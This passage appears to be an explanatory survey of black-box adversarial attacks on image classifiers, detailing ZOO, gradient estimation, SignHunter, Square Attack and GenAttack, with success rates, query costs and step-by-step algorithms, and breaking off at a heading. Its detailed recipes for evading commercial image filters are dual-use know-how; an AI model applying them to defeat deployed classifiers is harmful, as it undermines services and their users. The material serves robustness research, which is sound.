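# Gradient-free black-box attacks on image classifiers compared with transfer attacks from substitute models

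## What the attacker can see and what is counted

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier misclassifies it. Anyone who has the network's weights can make such images with little computation. Many classifiers, though, run behind a web service or inside an app, where an outsider can submit images and read the outputs but cannot inspect the model. Attacks under this restriction are called black-box attacks, and the model under attack is called the target model.

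The attacker has two main options. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many altered images and uses its outputs to decide what to try next. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model whose weights are available, then submits it to the target, hoping it makes the same mistake. How the two compare depends on what the attacker can see of the target and which resources are counted.

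### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and an image with $d$ values (height times width times colour channels) is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. The classifier $f$ turns it into $K$ scores, one per class, and the highest score gives the predicted class. Suppose the prediction for $x$ is the correct class $y$. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, call $\hat{x}$ an adversarial example for $x$ if

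$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the last condition only ensures that the result is still a valid image.

Most papers measure the change to an image in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, and it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. On a 299 × 299 colour image, moving every value by 0.05 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 26. Andriushchenko and colleagues set their l2 budget at 5 for tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with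 1,000 classes. Spread evenly over an image of the same size, a length of 5 allows less than 0.01 per value. Both norms are stand-ins for what a person would notice, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) called the best measure of similarity an open question in *ZOO*.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class $t$, which on ImageNet means hitting one label where an untargeted attacker has 999 to choose from. An attacker who sees scores can turn either goal into a single number to push down. For the untargeted case a common choice is the margin

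$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}),$$

the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Once it falls below zero, the prediction has flipped. The targeted version is $\max_{j\neq t} f_j(\hat{x}) - f_t(\hat{x})$.

### Attacks with and without gradients

In the white-box setting the attacker has the weights, and one backward pass gives the derivative of a loss with respect to every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, $\hat{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x,y))$, where $J$ is the training loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random start and clips the image back into the budget after each. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest successful change, with no fixed budget, by minimising the squared l2 distance plus a weighted loss that reaches its minimum once the attack works.

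Hide the weights and the backward pass is gone. The obvious repair is to nudge a pixel value up and down and watch the score. Chen and colleagues did this in ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone). For the $i$-th pixel value they estimated

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x+h e_i) - f(x-h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001,$$

where $f$ is now the attack loss and $e_i$ changes only that value. Each estimate takes two queries. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that appears in much of this literature, takes images of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. A white-box attacker gets the same thing from one backward pass, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. At a hundred steps the bill is over 50 million queries for one picture.

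Chen and colleagues updated randomly chosen values in batches of 128 and confined the perturbation to a 32 × 32 × 3 grid, which they then enlarged to full image size. For hard cases, they refined the grid in stages and sampled more often in regions where the perturbation was already changing most. The untargeted attack, capped at 1,500 batches (384,000 queries), succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, with an average l2 distortion about three times that of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. They demonstrated the targeted attack on a single ImageNet image, chosen for its difficulty, in which the goal was to make Inception-v3 classify a bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded at batch 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries.

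A single bagel image is weak evidence, but a larger test points the same way. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the original ZOO code on 100 ImageNet images with random target classes. ZOO succeeded on 18% of them, with a median of 2.6 million queries. The researchers were promoting a rival attack, so the result calls for some caution, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to tuning.

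ZOO attacks the target model directly, so it loses nothing in transfer. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, it reached 98.9% targeted success, compared with 26.7% for the better of two transfer attacks from a trained substitute (a model fitted to the target's answers). But ZOO needs many queries, and commercial services charge for them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, quote a rate of at least 2.40 dollars per thousand queries for one image filter. At that rate, the grand piano attack would have cost over 9,000 dollars.

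Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by dropping the pixel-by-pixel estimate. They drew $n$ random noise images $u_i$, added and subtracted each one, and weighted it by the resulting difference in score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i ,$$

where $F$ is the score and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. This costs $2n$ queries, and the attacker picks $n$; the image size no longer dictates it. The estimate is rough, but a rough one will often do, since the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative anyway. They put the saving over earlier gradient-estimation attacks at two to three orders of magnitude.

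### Levels of access

All of this assumes that the target returns a score for every class, but real services often return less. Ilyas and colleagues distinguished three levels of access and attacked the same Inception-v3 network under each, with random target classes and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The services are their examples from 2018.

| What one answer contains | Service with this kind of access | Success rate | Median queries |
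|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Clarifai's filter for indecent images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Scores for the top k classes (here k = 1) | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Labels only (here the top one) | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

A score-based attack reads the classifier's scores, while a decision-based, or hard-label, attack reads only the label. In the table, losing the last score multiplies the number of queries by more than fifty, but this mostly reflects one query-heavy method rather than the loss of information itself. With no score to read, Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute by sending in many noisy copies of the image and counting how often the classifier still returned the target class. Better ways of using labels have since appeared.

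The middle row of the table covers top-k scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for this setting, the one in the table. They built a stronger one by adapting Square Attack, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, still beat it at most query counts. Extra information can't make the attacker's problem harder, because the attacker can ignore it, so the gap is probably due to how few people have worked on top-k attacks, even though many commercial services return top-k scores. Full scores still give the attacker the most information, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

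In the most restrictive setting, which Chen and colleagues called "no-box", the attacker gets no answers from the target before the final attempt. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the condition as zero queries to the target while the attacker generates the adversarial example. Only a transfer attack works here, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such attacks, attributes the large amount of research on them to the lack of any contact with the target. The condition also rules out training a substitute on the target's answers, since that uses queries beforehand. The attacker therefore needs an independent substitute, such as a public pretrained model.

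### What the attacker brings along

A threat model, the list of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, covers the attacker's data as well as their access to the target. Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by how far the attacker's initial data overlaps with the target's training data, in images and in labels, and by whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. An attacker who downloads a public pretrained model may have no data of their own but still benefit from the millions of images used to train it, so Suya and colleagues classify such attacks by the pretrained model's training data.

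A large share of transfer results assume a substitute model whose training data closely matches the target's. Suya and colleagues think the most common attacker in practice has many images that are only loosely similar to the target's training data, but their survey found no work on that case.

Query counts leave out computing time, the other resource an attack uses. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that when attacks save queries by using a substitute, the reported saving leaves out the computation needed to train the substitute, which is heavy at ImageNet scale. When comparing transfer attacks, researchers usually give each attack the same number of local optimisation steps, although a step may take far longer in one attack than in another. When Suya and colleagues allowed equal time instead, some attacks completed more steps and reached higher success rates.

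### Success rates and query counts

A query is one image sent to the target and one answer received. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out in its definition of a query budget that one step of an attack may take several queries, since it may try several candidates. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the attacker turns into adversarial examples within the perturbation budget and the query limit. Researchers normally leave out images that the target already misclassifies. Every success rate should be reported with its query limit, because limits vary. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries per image as standard for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, whereas Ilyas and colleagues let their targeted attack with full scores run to a million.

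A few images that need many queries can raise the mean query count far above the median. In the tests that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on Inception-v3, an earlier attack called Bandits had a mean of 957 queries and a median of 218. Both figures usually cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on hard images looks more efficient than it is. In the same tests, at an l2 budget of 5, an attack called SimBA averaged 651 queries but failed on 35.5% of the images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and failed on 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

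These measures suit an attacker who has to find an adversarial example within a fixed budget. Many attacks instead begin with an image that the target already misclassifies, perhaps a photograph of something else, and shrink its distance from the original while keeping the wrong label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) associates the first task with score-based attacks and the second with decision-based ones. Decision-based attacks see only labels, and small changes close to the original image all return the same label, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. At the border between two classes, small changes can flip the label, so each answer is informative. ZOO is an exception to the split, since it reads scores but minimises distance.

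An attack that works by shrinking the distortion has an adversarial example whenever it is stopped, though the image may be clearly different from the original. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh et al., 2019) therefore reports the median distortion after a given number of queries. It also reports the share of images whose distortion has fallen below a threshold by then, which is the figure to compare with a fixed-budget success rate.

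### Masked gradients and gradient-free attacks

Some defended models resist attack only through gradient masking, which means their gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Rounding pixel values to a few levels has this effect because the model's output stays constant under tiny input changes and then jumps. Attacks that estimate gradients from tiny input differences can encounter the same constant output.

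Adversarial training is a different sort of defence, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The aim is to leave fewer adversarial examples within the budget, not just to make them harder to find.

Gradient masking is one reason researchers wanted attacks that do without gradients, but the term "gradient-free" has two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any attack that needs no access to the target's gradients, including ZOO and every other query attack that works from the target's answers alone. In the narrow sense, which *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) and the survey by Suya and colleagues both use, the attacker does not estimate a gradient either. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) similarly divides score-based attacks into zeroth-order optimisation and random search. A random search proposes a change and keeps it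 if the score of the correct class drops.

Square Attack, a random search, and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, are gradient-free in both senses. Sign-OPT is gradient-free only in the broad sense, because it sees only labels but uses them to estimate the gradient of the distance to the class boundary. Suya and colleagues report that, on neural networks, gradient estimation works better for shrinking the perturbation, while attacks that are gradient-free in the narrow sense tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in the l-infinity norm.

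## Random search: Square Attack

Random search proposes a random change and keeps it if it helps, a method that dates to work by Rastrigin in 1963. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction that would help, so plain random search would waste most of its queries. Square Attack uses the same loop but restricts each random change to a single square of the image.

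### Earlier search attacks

Three earlier attacks also searched by proposing changes and checking the score. One of them, SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, picks a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, tries adding it to the image and then subtracting it, and keeps whichever change helps. Its steps are small, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it can't undo a poor one, because every later direction is perpendicular to it. In their l2 tests, SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the perturbation reached its size limit.

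The other two attacks consider only extreme perturbations, in which every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, either up or down. Parsimonious lays a coarse grid over the image, gives each cell a sign, flips signs where that helps, and then repeats the process on a finer grid. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, arrived at a similar procedure, SignHunter, from the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss the attacker wants to raise, and let $q$ be a list of $n$ signs, one per pixel value. For a small step along $q$, the loss rises in proportion to

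$$q^\top g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i g_i .$$

Each term is largest when $q_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, whatever the other signs are, so the attacker can determine the signs in groups. SignHunter begins with random signs, flips all of them, and keeps the flip if the loss rises. It then does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on.

Suppose all gradient entries have the same size and the starting signs are right in the first half and wrong in the second. Three flips are then enough to find the whole sign vector, whereas flipping values one at a time would take $n+1$ queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also proved that a complete run does at least as well as the white-box fast gradient sign method if score differences approximate the slope well. For the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image, a complete run takes about a million queries. In practice the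 attack usually succeeds after a few hundred, partly because it doesn't need all the signs. In their tests on three networks, the correct signs for the largest 30% of gradient entries produced a misclassification rate of about 70%.

Search and gradient estimation can be hard to tell apart. For example, Zheng and colleagues classify SignHunter as gradient estimation, but Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same steps as local search on a grid that becomes finer.

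### The algorithm under the l-infinity norm

Square Attack uses the untargeted margin as its loss. It first adds one-pixel-wide vertical stripes to the image. In each stripe, each colour channel shifts by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, which gives eight possible stripe colours. The first query tests this striped image. If the target still classifies it correctly, the attack repeats the following steps.

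1. Look up the current side length $h$ in a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a position for an $h \times h$ square uniformly at random, anywhere it fits inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, draw $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ and add it to every value of that channel inside the square.
4. Clip each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original image, then to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the target with the result. Keep the change if the margin loss has fallen, and discard it otherwise.

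The attack stops as soon as the loss is negative or the queries run out. Each pass through the loop costs one query.

The $2\epsilon$ in the third step lets a single change reverse an earlier one. For example, with a budget of 0.05, the stripes might raise a red value from 0.40 in the original image to 0.45. Drawing $-0.10$ then lowers it to 0.35, the minimum allowed, while drawing $+0.10$ raises it to 0.55, which clipping brings back to 0.45. Within the square, each channel's perturbation ends up with the sign just drawn, whatever it was before, so later squares can overwrite earlier ones, which has no equivalent in SimBA.

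Under the l-infinity norm, the allowed perturbations fill a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$ around the original image. Every image the attack tries is at a corner of this box, with each value $\epsilon$ above or below the original, unless clipping to the range 0 to 1 shortens the move. The sum $q^\top g$ suggests why corners are a good place to search. If the loss is roughly linear across the box, it is lowest at a corner, because each value contributes most when it moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the loss. Neural networks are not linear, but Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful l-infinity perturbations usually lie at or near corners, as earlier work on Parsimonious had also found.

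Because Square Attack stays at the corners, it only has to choose signs instead of searching over continuous values. Its perturbation therefore always uses the whole budget, and it never looks for a smaller one. It also doesn't estimate gradients from small input differences, so masked gradients affect it less. It is part of AutoAttack, a suite of attacks for testing defences.

### The size schedule

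The only setting to choose is $p$, the share of the image that each of the first squares covers. A square's side length is the whole number closest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ for an image $w$ pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. For a 224-pixel image and the recommended $p = 0.05$, this gives the following side lengths.

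| Iterations completed | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares make coarse changes early on, and smaller ones later refine the result, much as gradient methods shorten their steps. The schedule depends only on the iteration count, not on the loss. If the attacker changes the iteration limit, the halving points move in proportion, so a run limited to 100,000 iterations would keep its largest squares for the first 100.

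Tuning $p$ on the target uses queries, so it helps that the exact value makes little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried starting values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The attack succeeded on every image at every setting, with a mean below 140 queries and a median below 20.

### The l2 version

The l2 constraint limits the length of the whole perturbation to $\epsilon$, rather than limiting each value separately. Once the perturbation reaches that length, increasing it in one place requires reducing it elsewhere. The l2 version therefore picks two windows of the same size at random, erases the perturbation in the second, and moves its "mass" to the first.

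Let $\nu$ be the current perturbation, $W_1$ and $W_2$ the two windows, and $c$ the number of colour channels. In channel $i$, the length available for the first window is

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1\cup W_2,\,i}\|_2^2 + \frac{\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2}{c}} .$$

The fraction restores any length lost when clipping kept pixel values between 0 and 1. If nothing was lost, and two separate windows hold perturbations of length 3 and 4 in one channel, the first window ends up with length 5 and the second with zero. The attack combines the first window's existing perturbation with a new pattern of random sign, then scales the result to length $\epsilon_i$. The whole perturbation then has length exactly $\epsilon$ before the next clipping.

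The new pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre and fading towards its edges without reaching zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful l2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes on a few pixels. The attack starts by tiling the image with a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns. In the l2 tests, the choice of starting perturbation made little difference, but giving every value in the pattern its own random sign raised the mean number of queries from 616 to 1,050.

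### Why squares

The case for squares comes from the way convolutional networks read an image. Their first layer slides small filters across it, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers. If the attacker changes a set $S$ of pixels by at most $\epsilon$ each, the output of an $s \times s$ filter with weights $w_{ij}$ at a given position changes by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{over}\,S} |w_{ij}| ,$$

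where the sum runs over the filter cells that lie on changed pixels. This bound is largest when the filter lies entirely inside the changed region. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a square (or the nearest thing to one) contains the most complete filter positions.

A 7 × 7 filter fits entirely inside a 50 × 50 square at 44 × 44 = 1,936 positions. It fits inside a 25 × 100 rectangle, which has the same area, at 19 × 94 = 1,786 positions, about 8% fewer. If the same 2,500 pixels were scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, there would almost certainly be no position where the filter covered only those pixels. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to change neighbouring pixels together, but a much weaker one to prefer squares to other compact shapes.

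The proof gives an upper limit on the change in the first layer's output, which later layers transform before the network produces class scores. A filter reaches the limit only if the signs of the changes match the signs of its weights. Many filters detect edges and have weights that roughly cancel, so a uniform change to a patch affects their output mainly at the patch's border. Andriushchenko and colleagues present the argument as intuition.

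The Square Attack paper also justifies using one sign per channel on the grounds that gradients of image classifiers tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is constant over an $h \times h$ block, a uniform change adds up $h^2$ contributions in the same direction. With independent random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the remainder grows only in proportion to $h$. For a $50 \times 50$ square, the uniform change has an effect of 2,500 units, compared with roughly 50 for random signs.

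### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved a convergence result for random search on a smooth function $g$. It requires that the random changes $\delta_t$ average to zero and satisfy two conditions for every direction $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2 C, \qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\gamma_t\|v\|_2 .$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ are positive constants. The first condition limits the size of the changes, and the second ensures that on average they have some component in every direction, so that the search can't miss the way down. With steps of size $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations,

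$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $g$ can change. The right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows, so the search gets close to a point where the gradient vanishes. Such a point need not be an adversarial example.

The attack as used does not meet the second condition. For example, if a direction $v$ alternates between +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, a 2 × 2 square with a single sign per channel covers two of each, so its inner product with $v$ is always zero. A search that used only such squares could never move along $v$. The condition holds if every value in the square gets its own random sign, and the theorem covers this variant. The theorem also leaves out the clipping to the allowed box and assumes smooth activation functions, which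 rules out the common ReLU. It shows that random search with square updates is sound in principle, but the evidence for the attack's actual design is experimental.

### What each design choice adds

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on every image, so the query counts are comparable.

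| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
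| Square | One per channel | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from grouping the pixels. With one sign per channel, moving from scattered pixels to squares cuts the mean number of queries from 339 to 73, while squares save only 20 queries compared with rectangles. Shape may not account for all of that smaller difference. The rectangles had random side lengths, so their area matched that of the square only on average and varied a good deal from one query to the next.

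The convergence theorem covers a variant that changes squares and uses a separate sign for each value. This variant needs about twice as many queries on average as the final attack, but it still performs much better than changing scattered pixels.

The stripes help mainly with easy images. In the scattered-pixel version with one sign per value, they cut the median number of queries from 132 to 48 but leave the mean nearly unchanged. With squares, they more than halve the median and lower the mean by a fifth. Over ten runs with vertical stripes, the mean was 72 with a standard deviation of 2, so the random seed has little effect. Horizontal stripes gave a mean of 83 and randomly placed starting squares gave 90, so the direction of the stripes has some effect.

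### Untargeted results on ImageNet

For the main comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks with the same budget and query limit. The other attacks included SignHunter, Parsimonious and Bandits. Bandits estimates gradients using information from earlier steps and assumes neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Two more attacks were evolution strategies, which refine a distribution of candidate perturbations. Each cell gives the mean queries, median queries and failure rate in per cent, in that order.

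| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 / 0.3 | 73 / 11 / 0.0 | 31 / 1 / 0.0 |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 / 1.0 | 129 / 39 / 0.1 | 95 / 43 / 0.3 |
| Evolution strategy, discrete (diagonal CMA) | 424 / 20 / 2.3 | 417 / 20 / 1.2 | 211 / 2 / 0.5 |
| Evolution strategy, continuous (CMA) | 630 / 259 / 0.8 | 270 / 143 / 0.0 | 219 / 107 / 0.1 |
| Parsimonious | 722 / 237 / 1.5 | – | – |
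| Bandits | 957 / 218 / 3.4 | 727 / 136 / 1.4 | 394 / 36 / 2.0 |

SignHunter's mean query count is the closest to Square Attack's on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but it is still 1.8 to 3 times as high across the three networks. The discrete evolution strategy has a slightly lower median than Square Attack on Inception-v3, but it fails more often and its mean is over twice as high. The averages include only successful attacks, which if anything understates Square Attack's lead.

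A median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the initial random stripes were enough for at least half the images. On ResNet-50, half the attacks finished within 11 queries, when the squares had barely begun to shrink. The rest of the size schedule matters only for harder images, where the loss usually falls gradually over many squares.

The researchers ran the original code for Bandits and SignHunter but took the Parsimonious and evolution-strategy figures from the papers that introduced those attacks, so those figures come from different images. They also fixed a bug in the Bandits code, which then had a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16, compared with the 8.4% its developers had reported. A later replication supports the Square Attack figures. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran the attack on Inception-v3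 with the same budget and their own sample of 1,000 images. It succeeded on 99.6% of them, with a mean of 221 queries and a median of 31.

A budget of 0.05 is large enough to make the perturbations visible. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a budget of 4/255, less than a third as large, and described the resulting changes as imperceptible. The mean rose to 652 queries on ResNet-50 and 1,013 on Inception-v3, where the failure rate reached 5.4%. The very low query counts in the table therefore depend partly on the standard test's large budget.

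### Targeted results

A targeted attack could use the targeted margin as its loss, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this wasted queries. With 1,000 classes, the strongest rival to the target class keeps changing. One square lowers the score of one rival, the next square lowers another's, and they suspect that the changes tend to cancel out. They used the cross-entropy loss instead:

$$L(\hat{x}) = -f_t(\hat{x}) + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(\hat{x})} ,$$

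where $t$ is the target class. All the classes contribute to this loss, so it falls only when the target class gains on the field as a whole.

The l-infinity test on Inception-v3 used 1,000 images, random target classes and a limit of 100,000 queries. For this test, $p$ was set to 0.01, so the search began with smaller squares. Square Attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The best evolution strategy also had no failures and averaged 6,662 queries, while Parsimonious averaged 7,184. SignHunter averaged 8,814 on only 100 images, and Bandits averaged 25,341 and failed on 7.5%.

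Square Attack thus needed about 23 times as many queries to reach one chosen class as to reach any wrong class on the same network. The stripes can't help much with this, since they don't push the image towards any particular class. Under the l2 norm, the targeted version was less reliable than competing attacks, failing on 33.5% of images compared with 24.5% for Bandits.

### Vision transformers and newer search methods

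All these results come from convolutional networks, and both the filter argument and the striped start were designed for them. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and the attack succeeded on every image with an average of 48 to 86 queries, depending on the network. Those networks are still convolutional, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them through self-attention, so information from distant parts of the image can combine at an early stage.

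The filter argument applies to vision transformers only in a weaker form. The common ViT-B/16 model first computes weighted sums over separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which behave like a filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. Changes concentrated in a few patches can still change these sums a lot, but within a patch the bound doesn't depend on whether the changed pixels form a square. A version of the argument for transformers would favour squares aligned with the patch grid, whereas Square Attack places its squares anywhere.

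Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded against ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of 1,000 images. The mean was 204 queries, slightly lower than on Inception-v3, but the median was 102, more than three times as high as on Inception-v3. They conclude that the striped start works poorly on transformers.

They did not test another start, so the explanation remains unproven, but it fits the other evidence. In the ResNet-50 tests, removing the stripes also raised the median far more than the mean. The other two attacks that Krone and colleagues ran showed no comparable jump. SimBA's median fell from 1,021 on Inception-v3 to 690 on ViT-B/16, and the median for their own attack, RIBA, rose only from 66 to 79. Square Attack seems to lose its quick successes on transformers, while the search that follows still works. These measurements don't show whether squares are the best shape for that search.

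Zheng and colleagues found that most query attacks needed more queries per unit of success on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T than on ResNet-50 or VGG-19. ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network, so the difference is not simply between convolutional networks and transformers. They attribute it to smoother boundaries between classes.

Newer search methods have beaten Square Attack in some settings. RIBA trains a small model for each image to predict which perturbations will lower the margin, and uses it to choose which to try next. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's small images, it needed a mean of 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack. On ViT-B/16, it had the lower median, 79, but a much higher mean, 311. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower mean and median, but on the hardest 5% of images for each attack, RIBA needed a mean of 2,069 queries and Square Attack needed 2,779.

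More elaborate optimisation does not by itself reduce the number of queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a method that moves a group of candidate perturbations towards a weighted average favouring the best ones. When searching over low-resolution perturbations, it needed a mean of 417, 250 and 140 queries on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 respectively, well above the figures Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported for Square Attack. Zheng and colleagues still rank Square Attack first among the score-based random searches in their benchmark, though the strongest score-based attacks overall also use a substitute model.

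## Genetic search: GenAttack

GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks with an l-infinity budget. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate images and creates new ones by mixing pairs and adding random changes, whereas Square Attack keeps one candidate and tries one change at a time. GenAttack uses the target model's class probabilities and does not estimate gradients.

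### One generation

GenAttack starts with $N$ copies of the original image ($N$ is 6 in the paper's experiments) and adds random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ to every value of every copy. Each round, or generation, then goes as follows.

1. Query the target with each member $x$ of the population and compute its fitness, where $f_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants:

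$$F(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{j\neq t} f_j(x) .$$

2. Stop if the target assigns class $t$ to the fittest member.
3. Copy the fittest member unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each of the other $N-1$ places, draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{F/\tau}$. This is the softmax function, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly it favours fitter members.
5. Crossover: build a child by taking each value from one parent or the other at random.
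6. Mutation: give each value of the child a chance $\rho$ of receiving extra noise between $-\alpha\epsilon$ and $+\alpha\epsilon$.
7. Clip the child to within $\epsilon$ of the original image.

Copying the best member means that the best fitness found so far can never get worse, however badly the children turn out.

The probabilities sum to 1, so the fitness equals $\log\big(f_t/(1-f_t)\big)$, the log-odds of the target class. Alzantot and colleagues use the logarithms for numerical stability, but they also have a large effect on selection. Huawei (2019) left them out of its version of the attack, which uses the plain difference between the target probability and the sum of the others. Suppose two candidates have target probabilities of 0.01% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.3, the default in both programs, Huawei's rule picks the better candidate only about 7% more often than the worse one.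 The rule with logarithms picks it nearly five million times as often. Targeted attacks on ImageNet usually begin with very small target probabilities, so selection without the logarithms would be close to random for much of the search.

### The crossover formula

According to the paper, each value of a child comes from the first parent with probability

$$p = \frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2} .$$

Suppose the first parent has a fitness of −8 and the second has −2, which correspond to target probabilities of about 0.03% and 12%. Then $p = -8/-10 = 0.8$, and the much worse parent supplies 80% of the child.

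This happens in every generation. Fitness is positive only when the target class has more than half the total probability, and by then the attack has already stopped because the target is the top class. Both parents therefore have negative fitness at every crossover, and the printed formula favours the worse one.

The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses the parents' selection probabilities instead:

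$$p = \frac{e^{F_1/\tau}}{e^{F_1/\tau}+e^{F_2/\tau}} .$$

In the same example, at a temperature of 0.3, the worse parent supplies about two values in a billion. Huawei's version also weights the parents by selection probability. The error is therefore probably only in the paper's text, but anyone who implements the attack from the paper alone will get a different algorithm.

Under the corrected rule, crossover mixes parents less than the biological analogy suggests. When two parents' fitness differs by 0.3, the fitter one contributes about 73% of the child, and when it differs by 1, about 97%. If the best of six members leads all the others by 1, it is chosen as both parents for about 72% of the children, which are then just mutated copies of it. GenAttack then behaves much like a random search that tries five changes to its best image and keeps the best result. Alzantot and colleagues didn't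 test a version without crossover, so it's unclear how much crossover contributes.

### Two changes for ImageNet

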